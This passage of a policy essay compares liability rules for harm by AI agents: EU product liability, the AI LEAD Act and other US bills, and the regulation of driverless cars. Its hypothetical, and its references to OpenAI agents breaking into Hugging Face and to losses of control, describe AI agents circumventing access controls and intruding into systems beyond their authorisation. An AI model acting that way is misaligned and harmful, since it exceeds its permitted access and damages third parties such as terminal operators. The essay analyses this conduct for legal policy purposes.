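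Arlen and Kraakman propose keeping companies strictly liable but reducing the penalty for those that monitor, report what they find and cooperate. In the example, reporting becomes the cheapest choice once the charge for an unreported intrusion exceeds $250,000, which is the $50,000 of harm divided by the 20% chance of being caught. Victims of reported intrusions still receive their full $50,000, because the discount applies only to the penalty. US federal sentencing guidelines already lower fines for organisations that have effective compliance programmes and report their own offences.

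The discount is harder to administer than the table makes it look. A company can install a monitoring system that nobody reads, so a court would have to judge whether the monitoring was adequate. That brings back much of the argument over reasonable care that strict liability was meant to avoid. The penalty also has to be large, and a judgment-proof deployer can ignore the part it could never pay. If such a deployer has $1 million in assets and its owner pays for monitoring out of pocket, it expects to lose all its assets in any of the three rows, and not monitoring saves $300,000.

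California's suit against OpenAI shows how a company's disclosures can be used against it. The state cites OpenAI's own figure of more than 80 losses of control as evidence of a continuing danger. It also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A lawyer advising another AI company could conclude that the company should disclose more, or that it should track fewer incidents. California's unfair competition statute allows judges to consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was when they set a fine. A judge could therefore impose a smaller fine on a company that monitored its agents and reported what they did, but a company deciding today whether to keep its logs has no assurance of that.

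## Product liability: the EU directive and US bills that look past the deployer

Under product liability, the maker of an AI agent pays for the harm if the software was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Unlike employer-style liability, which holds a company responsible for what the agent did, this doesn't require a court to decide whose act it was or whether software can commit a wrong. The defendant is therefore usually the developer, and a deployer that uses the product as sold largely avoids this kind of liability, even if it used the product badly.

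The EU now has a detailed product liability law that expressly covers AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Systems placed on the market before then stay under the old rules, and lawyers never agreed whether those rules treated software as a product.

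### Software as a product, and people as the only claimants

The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The agent that the freight broker rents is therefore a product, and its developer is a manufacturer. Free open-source software shared outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

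The new EU directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's highest court made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court ruled that an injured reader had no product liability claim, because the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom on a chatbot's advice has a better argument, since software that produces dangerous answers may itself be unsafe. Courts have yet to decide whether that argument works under the new directive.

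Only individuals, or those who take over their claims, such as an insurer that has already paid them, can recover compensation. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for damage to property used only for work, or for pure economic loss or discrimination alone.

If the broker's agent disables a port terminal in Rotterdam, neither the company that runs the terminal nor the truckers who sit idle outside therefore have a claim under the directive, however defective the agent was. But if the intrusion also sets an automated crane moving and the crane injures a dockworker, the dockworker can claim for the resulting €500,000 in lost earnings and medical costs.

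### Proving the defect

The dockworker must prove the injury, a defect in the agent, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use and misuse the product, what it will connect to, and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a company that builds a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This affects developers in much the same way that California's AB 316 affects everyone who builds or uses AI. Warnings help a developer less than they helped the chatbot company in Hangzhou, because under the directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

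The directive is stricter than negligence because a developer that tested its agent thoroughly is still liable if the agent turns out to be unsafe. But the developer owes nothing if the agent is as safe as the public may expect and still hurts someone. The agent's price will include the expected cost of defects but not of those other accidents, so the directive only partly solves the activity-level problem.

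An injured dockworker can't inspect a model. Once the dockworker has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The developer may even have to compile new documents from its records. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
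- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the dockworker needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and the court will then presume it. People injured by an AI system don't have to explain how it works. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

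These rules partly remove the incentive to keep no logs. If the law requires a product to record its operation and it can't, courts presume a defect. But a developer with no such duty can't disclose logs it never made, so it may still benefit from keeping none. The most useful records, which show what access the agent had, may also belong to the broker. The broker isn't a defendant in this claim, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

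A manufacturer's usual defence is that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from software it still controls, including a bad update or a missing security update. So a developer that hosts its model and can change it at any time will rarely be able to use the defence.

Developers have a better chance with the development-risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge then available. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter what the developer itself knew. Since the Hugging Face breach, no developer can plausibly argue that it was impossible to discover that agents break into other companies' systems, though it might still argue this about a new and more specific failure.

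### When the deployer becomes a manufacturer

Renting and using the agent does not make the broker liable under the directive. The broker becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent without the developer's involvement and then uses the new version. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it doesn't, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the developer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard.

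A broker that retrained a customer-service model to operate cranes would meet both conditions. Writing instructions for a booking agent and connecting it to the terminal's timetable would meet neither, and only adding restrictions would create no new hazard. Giving the agent an administrator's password it doesn't need is dangerous, but it probably counts as a way of using the product, especially if the developer expected customers to supply passwords. The directive therefore doesn't cover one of the most dangerous decisions an ordinary deployer makes. The dockworker could still sue the broker for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

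A deployer can also become a manufacturer without modifying anything. If the broker offers truckers a rented agent under its own brand, so that the broker appears to be the maker, it's liable as the manufacturer. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a broker that builds its own agent takes on liability it could have avoided by renting one.

### Keeping someone in the EU to sue

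Many AI developers are outside the EU, and an injured person may struggle to enforce a judgment against them. The directive therefore adds defendants further down the supply chain.

| Possible defendant | When the dockworker can sue | Likely position for an agent supplied online |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the agent, or of a defective component | Always | The developer, often in the US or China |
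| Importer | The manufacturer is outside the EU | May not exist if the developer supplies EU customers directly |
| Authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | Exists only if the developer has appointed one |
| Fulfilment service provider | The manufacturer is outside the EU, which also has no importer or representative | Unlikely, because the definition covers warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatch |
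| Distributor | It fails for a month to name one of the defendants above in the EU, or its own supplier | A software reseller |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, if an average consumer would think the platform supplied the product | An app store, for agents sold to consumers |

This works well for physical products such as toasters, because someone has to import and ship them. A foreign developer can supply an AI agent over the internet without an importer or warehouse. The EU's AI Act fills some of this gap by requiring most foreign developers of general-purpose models and high-risk systems to appoint a representative in the EU. The representative is itself liable for defects, so it has reason to demand financial security from the developer before taking the job.

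But the directive doesn't require any of these defendants to have insurance or a minimum amount of money. A representative could be a two-person office that would close after one large claim. If those liable are insolvent, EU countries can choose whether to compensate victims through a fund.

### National law and two abandoned proposals

EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* notes. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the dockworker would have to persuade judges to interpret existing law in line with the directive, or claim compensation from the state for the delay.

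EU countries can't make the directive's rules stricter or looser, with a few exceptions. They decide how to calculate compensation and whether it covers pain and suffering. They can also remove the development-risk defence for particular kinds of product, and countries that already do without it, such as Finland and Luxembourg, can keep doing so. The directive doesn't stop a country from making deployers strictly liable on grounds other than a defect.

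The European Parliament wanted a rule of that kind for the whole EU. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission to propose a law making the operators of listed high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Operators included whoever controlled the risk of using a system and benefited from its use, usually the deployer. They also included whoever kept shaping the technology in the background. For other AI systems, the law would have presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise. No operator could have avoided liability by blaming the system's autonomy. Companies could have claimed for damaged property, so the terminal would have had a chance of compensation.

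The Parliament's plan combined compulsory insurance with liability caps of €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or economic loss. The insurance would have guaranteed victims some payment even from a shell company. But the caps would have weakened a rich operator's incentive to take precautions, much as thin capital weakens a poor one's. If the agent does €10 million of damage and the law caps liability at €1 million, even a broker with €20 million has only €1 million at stake. Spending €200,000 on precautions that cut the risk by eight percentage points would reduce its expected liability by only €80,000, so it would have no reason of its own to take them, though its insurer might insist.

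The Commission did not take up strict liability for operators. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which still required claimants to prove fault but made that easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. These rules would have helped the terminal in a claim against a broker that handed out passwords carelessly. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The terminal's claim now depends on which country's law applies.

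### The AI LEAD Act

In the US, members of the Trump administration have argued for liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says it's legally unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

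Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of AI liability without new statutes. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. That ruling did not decide whether the developer must pay.

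The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would settle much of this by federal statute. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025, and two more senators joined them in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The bill would let people sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a product so defective that it was unreasonably dangerous. The last is a strict liability claim, so the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". Someone alleging careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill counts unexpected skills and behaviours as part of an AI system's design, so a developer couldn't easily argue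 that it never designed the agent to break into anything.

The bill covers a much broader range of harms than the EU directive, including financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. A self-employed trucker who lost a week's income outside the closed terminal gets nothing under the EU directive or ordinary US negligence law, but might have a claim under the bill.

The terminal itself might be unable to sue under the bill. The bill's headings refer to "harm to business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies, but the section that creates the right to sue gives it to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The terminal's right to sue may therefore depend on whether courts read "individual" to include a company.

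A deployer would be liable as a developer in two cases. The first is if it deliberately changes the system's purpose, function or use in a way the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. The second is if it intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse causes the harm. A broker that carelessly left an administrator's password within its agent's reach would probably fall outside both cases. State negligence law could still apply to the broker, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

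This gives developers a reason to describe the intended use narrowly. Suppose a developer tells customers not to connect its booking agent to a live scheduling system, although every customer does. The developer could then blame each customer for misuse. The bill lets courts infer the intended use from the way a product is marketed, but only if the developer hasn't specified one.

### When the deployer stands in for the developer

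A deployer that has done neither can ask the court to dismiss it from the case. The court must agree if the developer is a party, is within the court's reach, and can pay any likely judgment. If the developer is missing from the case because it is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can then try to recover that money and its legal costs from the developer.

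A deployer would therefore have good reason to find out who made its agent and whether that company could pay a large judgment. If a broker with $20 million rented a defective agent from a start-up that then went bankrupt, the broker could owe the whole $10 million for a disabled terminal, assuming the terminal could sue. The broker's right to reimbursement from the start-up would be nearly worthless. If the broker had put the agent in a subsidiary with $1 million, the terminal could collect only that $1 million.

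The rule has a gap when the developer is a party to the case but can't pay the full judgment. Suppose the start-up is still in business but has only $2 million to pay a $10 million judgment. The court can't dismiss the broker, because the developer can't pay in full. But the bill makes the deployer stand in for the developer only when the developer "is not a party". A judge could therefore read the bill as keeping the broker in the case without making it pay the missing $8 million.

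The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the US to receive legal papers before offering an AI system there. According to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, a developer that failed to do so could not deploy any system in the country, and the attorney general could seek an injunction. Unlike the EU's authorised representative, this agent would not owe the victim anything. The rule would help a victim start a lawsuit, but it may not help them collect the money.

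### Trahan's draft and the Future of Life Institute's bill

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. In her press release, carried by Targeted News Service, she calls it a discussion draft, meaning a text for comment that is not yet a bill before Congress. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This would help the terminal, which is a third party to both the developer and the broker.

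Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had circulated a broader draft in March. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* reports that the draft would create new liabilities for developers and deployers and override state AI regulation. Depending on the final wording, it could override AB 316 and the Colorado law.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, is aimed only at catastrophes. It would make the developer strictly liable, without proof of any defect, if its model caused one of these:

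- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

The bill counts harm from a single event or over any 12 months, so many small accidents can together count as a catastrophe. It applies only to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and capable of causing such harm. Developers that make a model together would each be liable for the whole loss. A developer that released a model's weights, the files needed to run it, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. Deployers would be exempt from the new liability, though people could still sue them for negligence.

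One terminal's $10 million loss is a hundredth of the property threshold. But the infrastructure threshold has no dollar figure, so closing a major port for several days might qualify. A developer facing a $10 million claim would have good reason to dispute whether the disruption was "significant". The bill is a proposal to legislators and has no legal force.

### Two failures and who should pay for them

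Suppose 100 brokers rent the same agent, and each faces the 10% yearly chance, described earlier, of disabling a terminal. That would mean an average of ten outages and $100 million of harm a year.

In one version, the cause is a defect in the model, which learned in training to get around access controls whenever no unloading slot is free. The developer can prevent eight of the ten outages by retraining the model for $5 million a year. The brokers can prevent the same eight by spending $200,000 each on precautions, or $20 million in total. The developer should bear this loss because the total cost, including the two remaining outages, is $25 million if the developer acts and $40 million if the brokers do.

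If the law made the brokers pay instead, they might still get the developer to fix the model, because the developer would need only an extra $50,000 from each. The fix lowers a broker's chance of losing its assets by eight percentage points, so it's worth $50,000 to any broker with more than $625,000 in assets. Even the $1 million broker, which would never spend $200,000 on precautions, would pay for it. But a shell entity with $100,000 would pay no more than $8,000, and no broker would pay unless it believed the fix worked, which is hard for a customer to check.

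In the other version, the model is sound, but one broker recklessly gives its agent an administrator's password for the terminal, left over from an old project, and sets no limits on what the agent may do. The broker could have deleted the password in a few minutes. The developer didn't know the password existed and could have prevented the outage only by blocking all passwords, which would have made the agent useless to the other 99 brokers. Here the broker should bear the loss. If the developer had to pay, the broker would have little reason to delete the password.

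The table shows who would pay under each law or proposal.

| | Defect in the model | Reckless permissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The developer pays the dockworker; the terminal has no claim | The developer pays the dockworker only if the agent was also defective; national law decides whether the broker pays |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer pays, or the broker if the developer is insolvent or out of reach | The broker pays if it intentionally misused the agent; state law covers carelessness |
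| Future of Life Institute's bill | The developer pays if the harm is catastrophic | The developer pays if the model caused a catastrophe; the broker may be liable for negligence |

All three deal better with the defective model than with the reckless broker. If the broker had only $1 million and the terminal could collect the other $9 million from the developer, the developer would have reason to check its customers' finances and charge more for risky permissions. It could also have the agent refuse administrator passwords unless the customer confirmed that they were needed. Making the developer cover the shortfall is a sensible backstop, but the developer should be able to recover as much as possible from the broker. Otherwise careful brokers would pay higher rents to subsidize protection for reckless ones.

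Contracts can undo any of these allocations of liability. The directive forbids terms that limit what an injured person can recover, but it doesn't stop a developer from requiring its customers to reimburse it. Suppose the defective model injures the dockworker, and the developer pays €500,000 and then claims that amount from the broker under their contract. If the broker can pay, the developer loses nothing, even though it is the only company able to correct the model. If the broker has no assets, the developer bears the cost and so has a reason to fix the model.

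The Future of Life Institute's bill would void such reimbursement clauses for frontier developers. The AI LEAD Act would ban contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm, but a developer could argue that a reimbursement clause does neither, because the victim still receives the full amount. For model defects, a clear ban on these clauses would improve safety more than another rule about whom the victim may sue.

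### Objections from developers and small deployers

Developers of general-purpose models can fairly object that they don't know what their customers will do. A company that sells an agent to freight brokers, hospitals and schools can't predict every system someone will connect to it. The directive partly addresses this objection by taking reasonably foreseeable use into account. The model bill's rule on released weights is harder on developers, since they can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Some might stop releasing models, and the bill's supporters would have to argue that preventing catastrophes justified the lost research and competition.

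Another problem is that the AI LEAD Act is broad enough to allow very large claims for purely financial losses. If a faulty update interrupted bookings at 50,000 small businesses and each lost $2,000, the claims would total $100 million without any injury or physical damage. US courts developed the rule against claims for pure economic loss partly to avoid liability on that scale. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) also criticises the bill's findings for saying that teenagers died after chatbots exploited them, when no court had yet found a chatbot company liable.

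The act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm had happened earlier. Developers can object that covering earlier harm doesn't make anyone safer, because no company can go back and take more care. It might compensate people who would otherwise get nothing, but the sponsors emphasise a different purpose. In their one-page summary for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, they argue that liability gives developers an incentive to design and deploy their products safely.

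Small deployers complain that they are held liable for software they can neither test nor fix. The Future of Life Institute accuses frontier developers of using contracts to push this liability onto smaller companies. The AI LEAD Act would protect a small broker when a solvent American developer is available to pay, but it could ruin the same broker if the developer went bankrupt. The broker might have followed every instruction and could not have known, when it signed the contract, that the developer would fail two years later.

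Careful brokers would respond by renting from the largest developers, which are the most likely to be able to pay. A start-up with a safer agent but only $2 million in the bank would lose customers to a large developer with a riskier agent, unless the start-up could get insurance.

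## Self-driving cars: a named operator who must show it can pay

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California or Texas must first get a permit in its own name and show that it can pay for accidents, through insurance or its own money. A freight broker can use an AI agent without notifying any government or showing that it could pay for an accident. Driverless taxi companies are often both developer and deployer. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, builds the driving system and runs the taxi service.

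Texas, California and Britain all make a person or company answer for how a driverless car behaves on the road, but that party is not always the one who pays when the car injures somebody.

### Texas: the software is the operator, but a company gets the ticket

Until 2025, Texas law treated the owner of a self-driving car as its operator, but only for deciding whether the car had broken a traffic law. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* deleted that wording. The driving system is now the operator whenever it is engaged, "including for purposes of assessing compliance" with traffic law, but police must give the ticket to the car's owner, or to the company that holds the state's authorisation if the car runs under one.

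The law has no matching rule for injuries. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi in Houston has to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability law. The new wording may even help the defence, because the taxi company could argue that the operator was the software, which owes nobody a duty of care. Employer-style liability has the same problem with AI agents, since it depends on the agent having committed a legal wrong. A court might well reject the company's argument on the grounds that the company chose to put the car on the road, but the statute doesn't require it to.

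A self-driving car needs only the same insurance as any other vehicle of its type and use. For a private car in Texas, that means $30,000 of cover for each injured person. Robotaxis must meet the rules for ride-hailing drivers, which require $1 million of cover during a booked ride.

According to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies that carry passengers or goods without a driver have needed an authorisation since 28 May 2026. To get one, a company mainly has to state that its cars can obey traffic law, carry a recording device, have insurance and can stop safely if the system fails. The department must approve any application that meets the requirements. The department can later suspend the authorisation if a car is unsafe and has seriously injured someone or is likely to, but it must first give the company time to fix the problem.

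### California: $5 million, and notices without fines

California regulates the manufacturers of self-driving cars. Before offering rides to the public, a manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

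The manufacturer must also prove that it can pay court judgments for deaths, injuries and property damage its cars cause. The California Vehicle Code's *Section § 38750* sets the amount at $5 million for testing. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, lets a manufacturer meet the requirement for public service with insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. This requirement is in addition to the coverage each vehicle's owner must have. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

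The three kinds of proof give manufacturers different incentives to be careful. A surety pays the victim if the manufacturer doesn't, and can then demand the money back, so a manufacturer with assets still bears the loss. An insurer normally bears the loss itself, so the manufacturer has a reason to be careful only if risky companies pay higher premiums. Self-insurance sets no money aside. The California Code of Regulations' *Certificate of Self-Insurance* requires audited accounts showing a net worth of at least $5 million over the previous three years, but a struggling company could lose that much before a victim's case reached court.

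Because the duty falls on the manufacturer, an owner can't escape it by splitting a fleet among small companies, as the taxi owner in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* did. But the bond is $5 million however many cars the manufacturer has on the road. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) reports that Waymo raised $5 billion in October 2026, a thousand times that amount, so the bond adds almost nothing to what Waymo already has at stake. It matters more for small newcomers, since it keeps out companies with no money and guarantees some compensation for the first people a newcomer injures.

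For years, the state had no way to ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. Police have been able to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" since 1 July 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car had endangered someone.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that the notice carries no specified penalty. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on each company to report its own violations. A company that doesn't report a violation can lose its permit, but only if the omission is discovered.

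A Texas ticket costs the company money immediately, but a few hundred dollars means little to a company that can raise billions. California's notices could have more effect if the DMV uses them to decide where to apply its new powers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the department can now limit a company's fleet size and restrict where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. Losing a fifth of its fleet for three months would cost Waymo far more than a large number of tickets.

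To get paid, an injured pedestrian still has to bring a claim and prove it, even if there was a ticket or notice. The ticket or notice may help, because American courts often treat breaking a traffic law as evidence of negligence.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. According to Goudkamp, a legal scholar, these rules took effect in April 2021 everywhere in the UK except Northern Ireland.

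If the victim was partly to blame, the insurer pays less. To decide how much less, a court must weigh the victim's fault against someone else's, so the act treats the car's behaviour as the fault of the liable party, normally the insurer. The insurer's liability for property damage is capped, currently at £1.2 million per accident, but there is no cap for injuries.

The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as a developer that supplied defective software. If the policyholder made forbidden changes to the software, or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety, the insurer must still pay an injured stranger but can recover the money from the policyholder.

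Suppose a fleet of 1,000 self-driving cars causes ten accidents a year, each costing £100,000. The insurer pays out £1 million, so it needs £1,000 a year from each car before its own costs. If it traces six of the accidents to a software defect and recovers £600,000 from the developer, the premium can fall to £400. The developer then pays for the accidents its software caused, and the fleet's owner pays for the rest through the premium. Doubling the number of cars doubles the owner's bill, which discourages the owner from running more cars, as strict liability would. The insurer pays the victims even if the owner couldn't afford to.

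Insurance makes developers answer for defects only if insurers try to recover the cost of claims from them. An insurer that handles thousands of claims is better placed than an injured pedestrian to find a pattern of defects, but it may not try to prove one when the claim is small. If it raises everyone's premiums instead, the developer has less reason to correct the software.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each approved type of car to have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives and must be of good financial standing. Someone sitting behind the wheel while the system drives can't be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it speeds, but still has duties such as keeping the car insured. Trips with nobody in charge need a licensed operator. The government has aimed to have the whole scheme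 in force in the second half of 2027.

| | Texas | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a traffic violation | The owner or authorisation holder gets the ticket | The manufacturer gets a notice with no set fine | The authorised company, once the 2024 act is fully in force |
| Who pays an injured pedestrian | Anyone the pedestrian can prove liable | Anyone the pedestrian can prove liable | The car's insurer, which can then recover from others |
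| Proof of funds | Ordinary motor insurance, or ride-hailing cover for robotaxis | $5 million from the manufacturer, plus the owner's cover | Compulsory insurance, and good financial standing for the authorised company |

### What the safety figures measure

Waymo's cars have had fewer liability claims than human drivers, but this does not by itself show that naming an operator and checking its finances makes driving safer. Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million autonomous miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. According to Waymo (2024), its cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, which have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86%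 and 90%.

Liability claims are a useful measure because they roughly follow fault. If another driver runs into a Waymo stopped at a red light, the claim is against that driver. But the injury result is based on few claims. Waymo had two injury claims where human drivers would have had about 26, and a third claim would have lowered the reduction from 92% to 88%.

No larger study has followed the claims study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on setting premiums for driverless cars, still relied on it in June 2026. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' trade association wants credible data on the number, cost and causes of claims before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

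Newer studies count crashes instead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined crash data from 2021 to 2024 covering about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. Its researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and 81% below for crashes with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

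The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways in that period, and robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt in a crash. Waymo's own more recent figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. They show 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable streets.

These measurements show only how safely one well-funded company drives. To isolate the effect of the liability rule, researchers would have to compare similar companies under different rules, or the same companies before and after a rule change.

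The closest thing to a comparison suggests that the law wasn't the main influence on crash rates. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports early driverless crash rates in San Francisco for Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors controlled. Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise had 58.6 in its pilot service and 63.9 in its commercial one. These rates are based on only about 14, 27 and 17 crashes respectively, and many crashes in such data are minor. But Cruise crashed about four times as often as Waymo even though both companies faced the same California rules and had a rich parent company.

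### What stopped Cruise

In August 2023, days after California allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock, Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles could formally sanction the company only by suspending or revoking its permit. The department chose to negotiate instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

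On 2 October, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits that month, after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. Cruise never regained the permits or resumed its taxi service, and General Motors announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the company.

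Damages accounted for little of this. Press reports put the pedestrian's settlement at between $8 million and $12 million. California requires operators to show they can pay only $5 million, so a company with just that minimum could have been unable to pay the victim in full. But the settlement was only about a thousandth of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise.

Losing the permits stopped the driverless service in Cruise's main market within weeks of the crash, while the company still had engineers and cars to pay for. Cruise then paused its driverless cars in other states, where it was still allowed to run them, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. Fear of losing customers may have played a part, but the service shut before riders had much chance to leave. General Motors eventually gave up, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition.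 The permits look like the decisive restraint, because a company that can't carry passengers can't catch up with its rivals.

The threat of losing its permits had not made Cruise careful enough. One likely reason is that companies know regulators hesitate to shut them down over moderate failures. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the DMV has acted against self-driving companies only twice since the state first allowed testing. The power to shrink a fleet or confine it to certain streets gives the DMV a milder penalty that it can use early.

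A permit can also change the behaviour of a company with few assets. The broker with $1 million skipped the $200,000 precautions because they were worth taking only for a broker with at least $2.5 million to lose. If an outage would also make it lose a permit worth $2 million in future profits, it would have $3 million at stake and would take the precautions. Its owner couldn't protect the permit by moving cash to a parent company. The terminal would still collect no more than $1 million, because revoking the permit wouldn't add to the money available for damages.

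This works only if the permit is hard to replace. In California, a new company would have to repeat the test miles and prepare another safety case. The Texas statute requires the department to approve any complete application and doesn't mention the record of the applicant's owners. Someone who lost an authorisation might therefore apply again through a new company.

### What an office agent lacks

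All of these rules rely on facts about cars that aren't true of the broker's agent. A car has a number plate that leads to its owner. It crashes in a particular place, usually in front of witnesses, and it carries a recorder. The operator of a driverless car must also report crashes to the federal government. When an agent disables a port terminal's scheduling system, the terminal's staff may see only that the system has stopped, and may not know that an AI was involved, let alone whose. Even OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only when the victim got in touch.

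Nobody needs a permit to run an office agent, so there is no permit to withdraw. Police can stop an unauthorised taxi on the street, but a company that has to shut down an agent can start another copy within minutes from a different account, perhaps in a different country.

Insurers would also struggle to price the risk. Calculating a crash rate requires both the number of crashes and the miles driven. IIHS could calculate one only for Waymo, because federal rules don't require companies to report mileage and the others hadn't volunteered it. California has now begun to require it. For office agents, there is no reliable count of either accidents or completed tasks. An insurer that can't tell careful brokers from careless ones has to charge them much the same, so careful brokers aren't rewarded with lower premiums.

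The amounts are also harder to set. Most car crashes hurt a few people, so $5 million covers nearly all of them, but one software fault can affect thousands of customers on the same day. A mild version of this has already happened with driverless cars. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops in the road that lasted two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times to have cars moved, and on one call they were on hold for 53 minutes.

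Most of the people stuck behind those cars lost only time, so, like the truckers outside the closed terminal, they would have had no claim. The DMV can respond to that kind of harm by limiting the fleet, but no regulator can tell the broker to run fewer agents.

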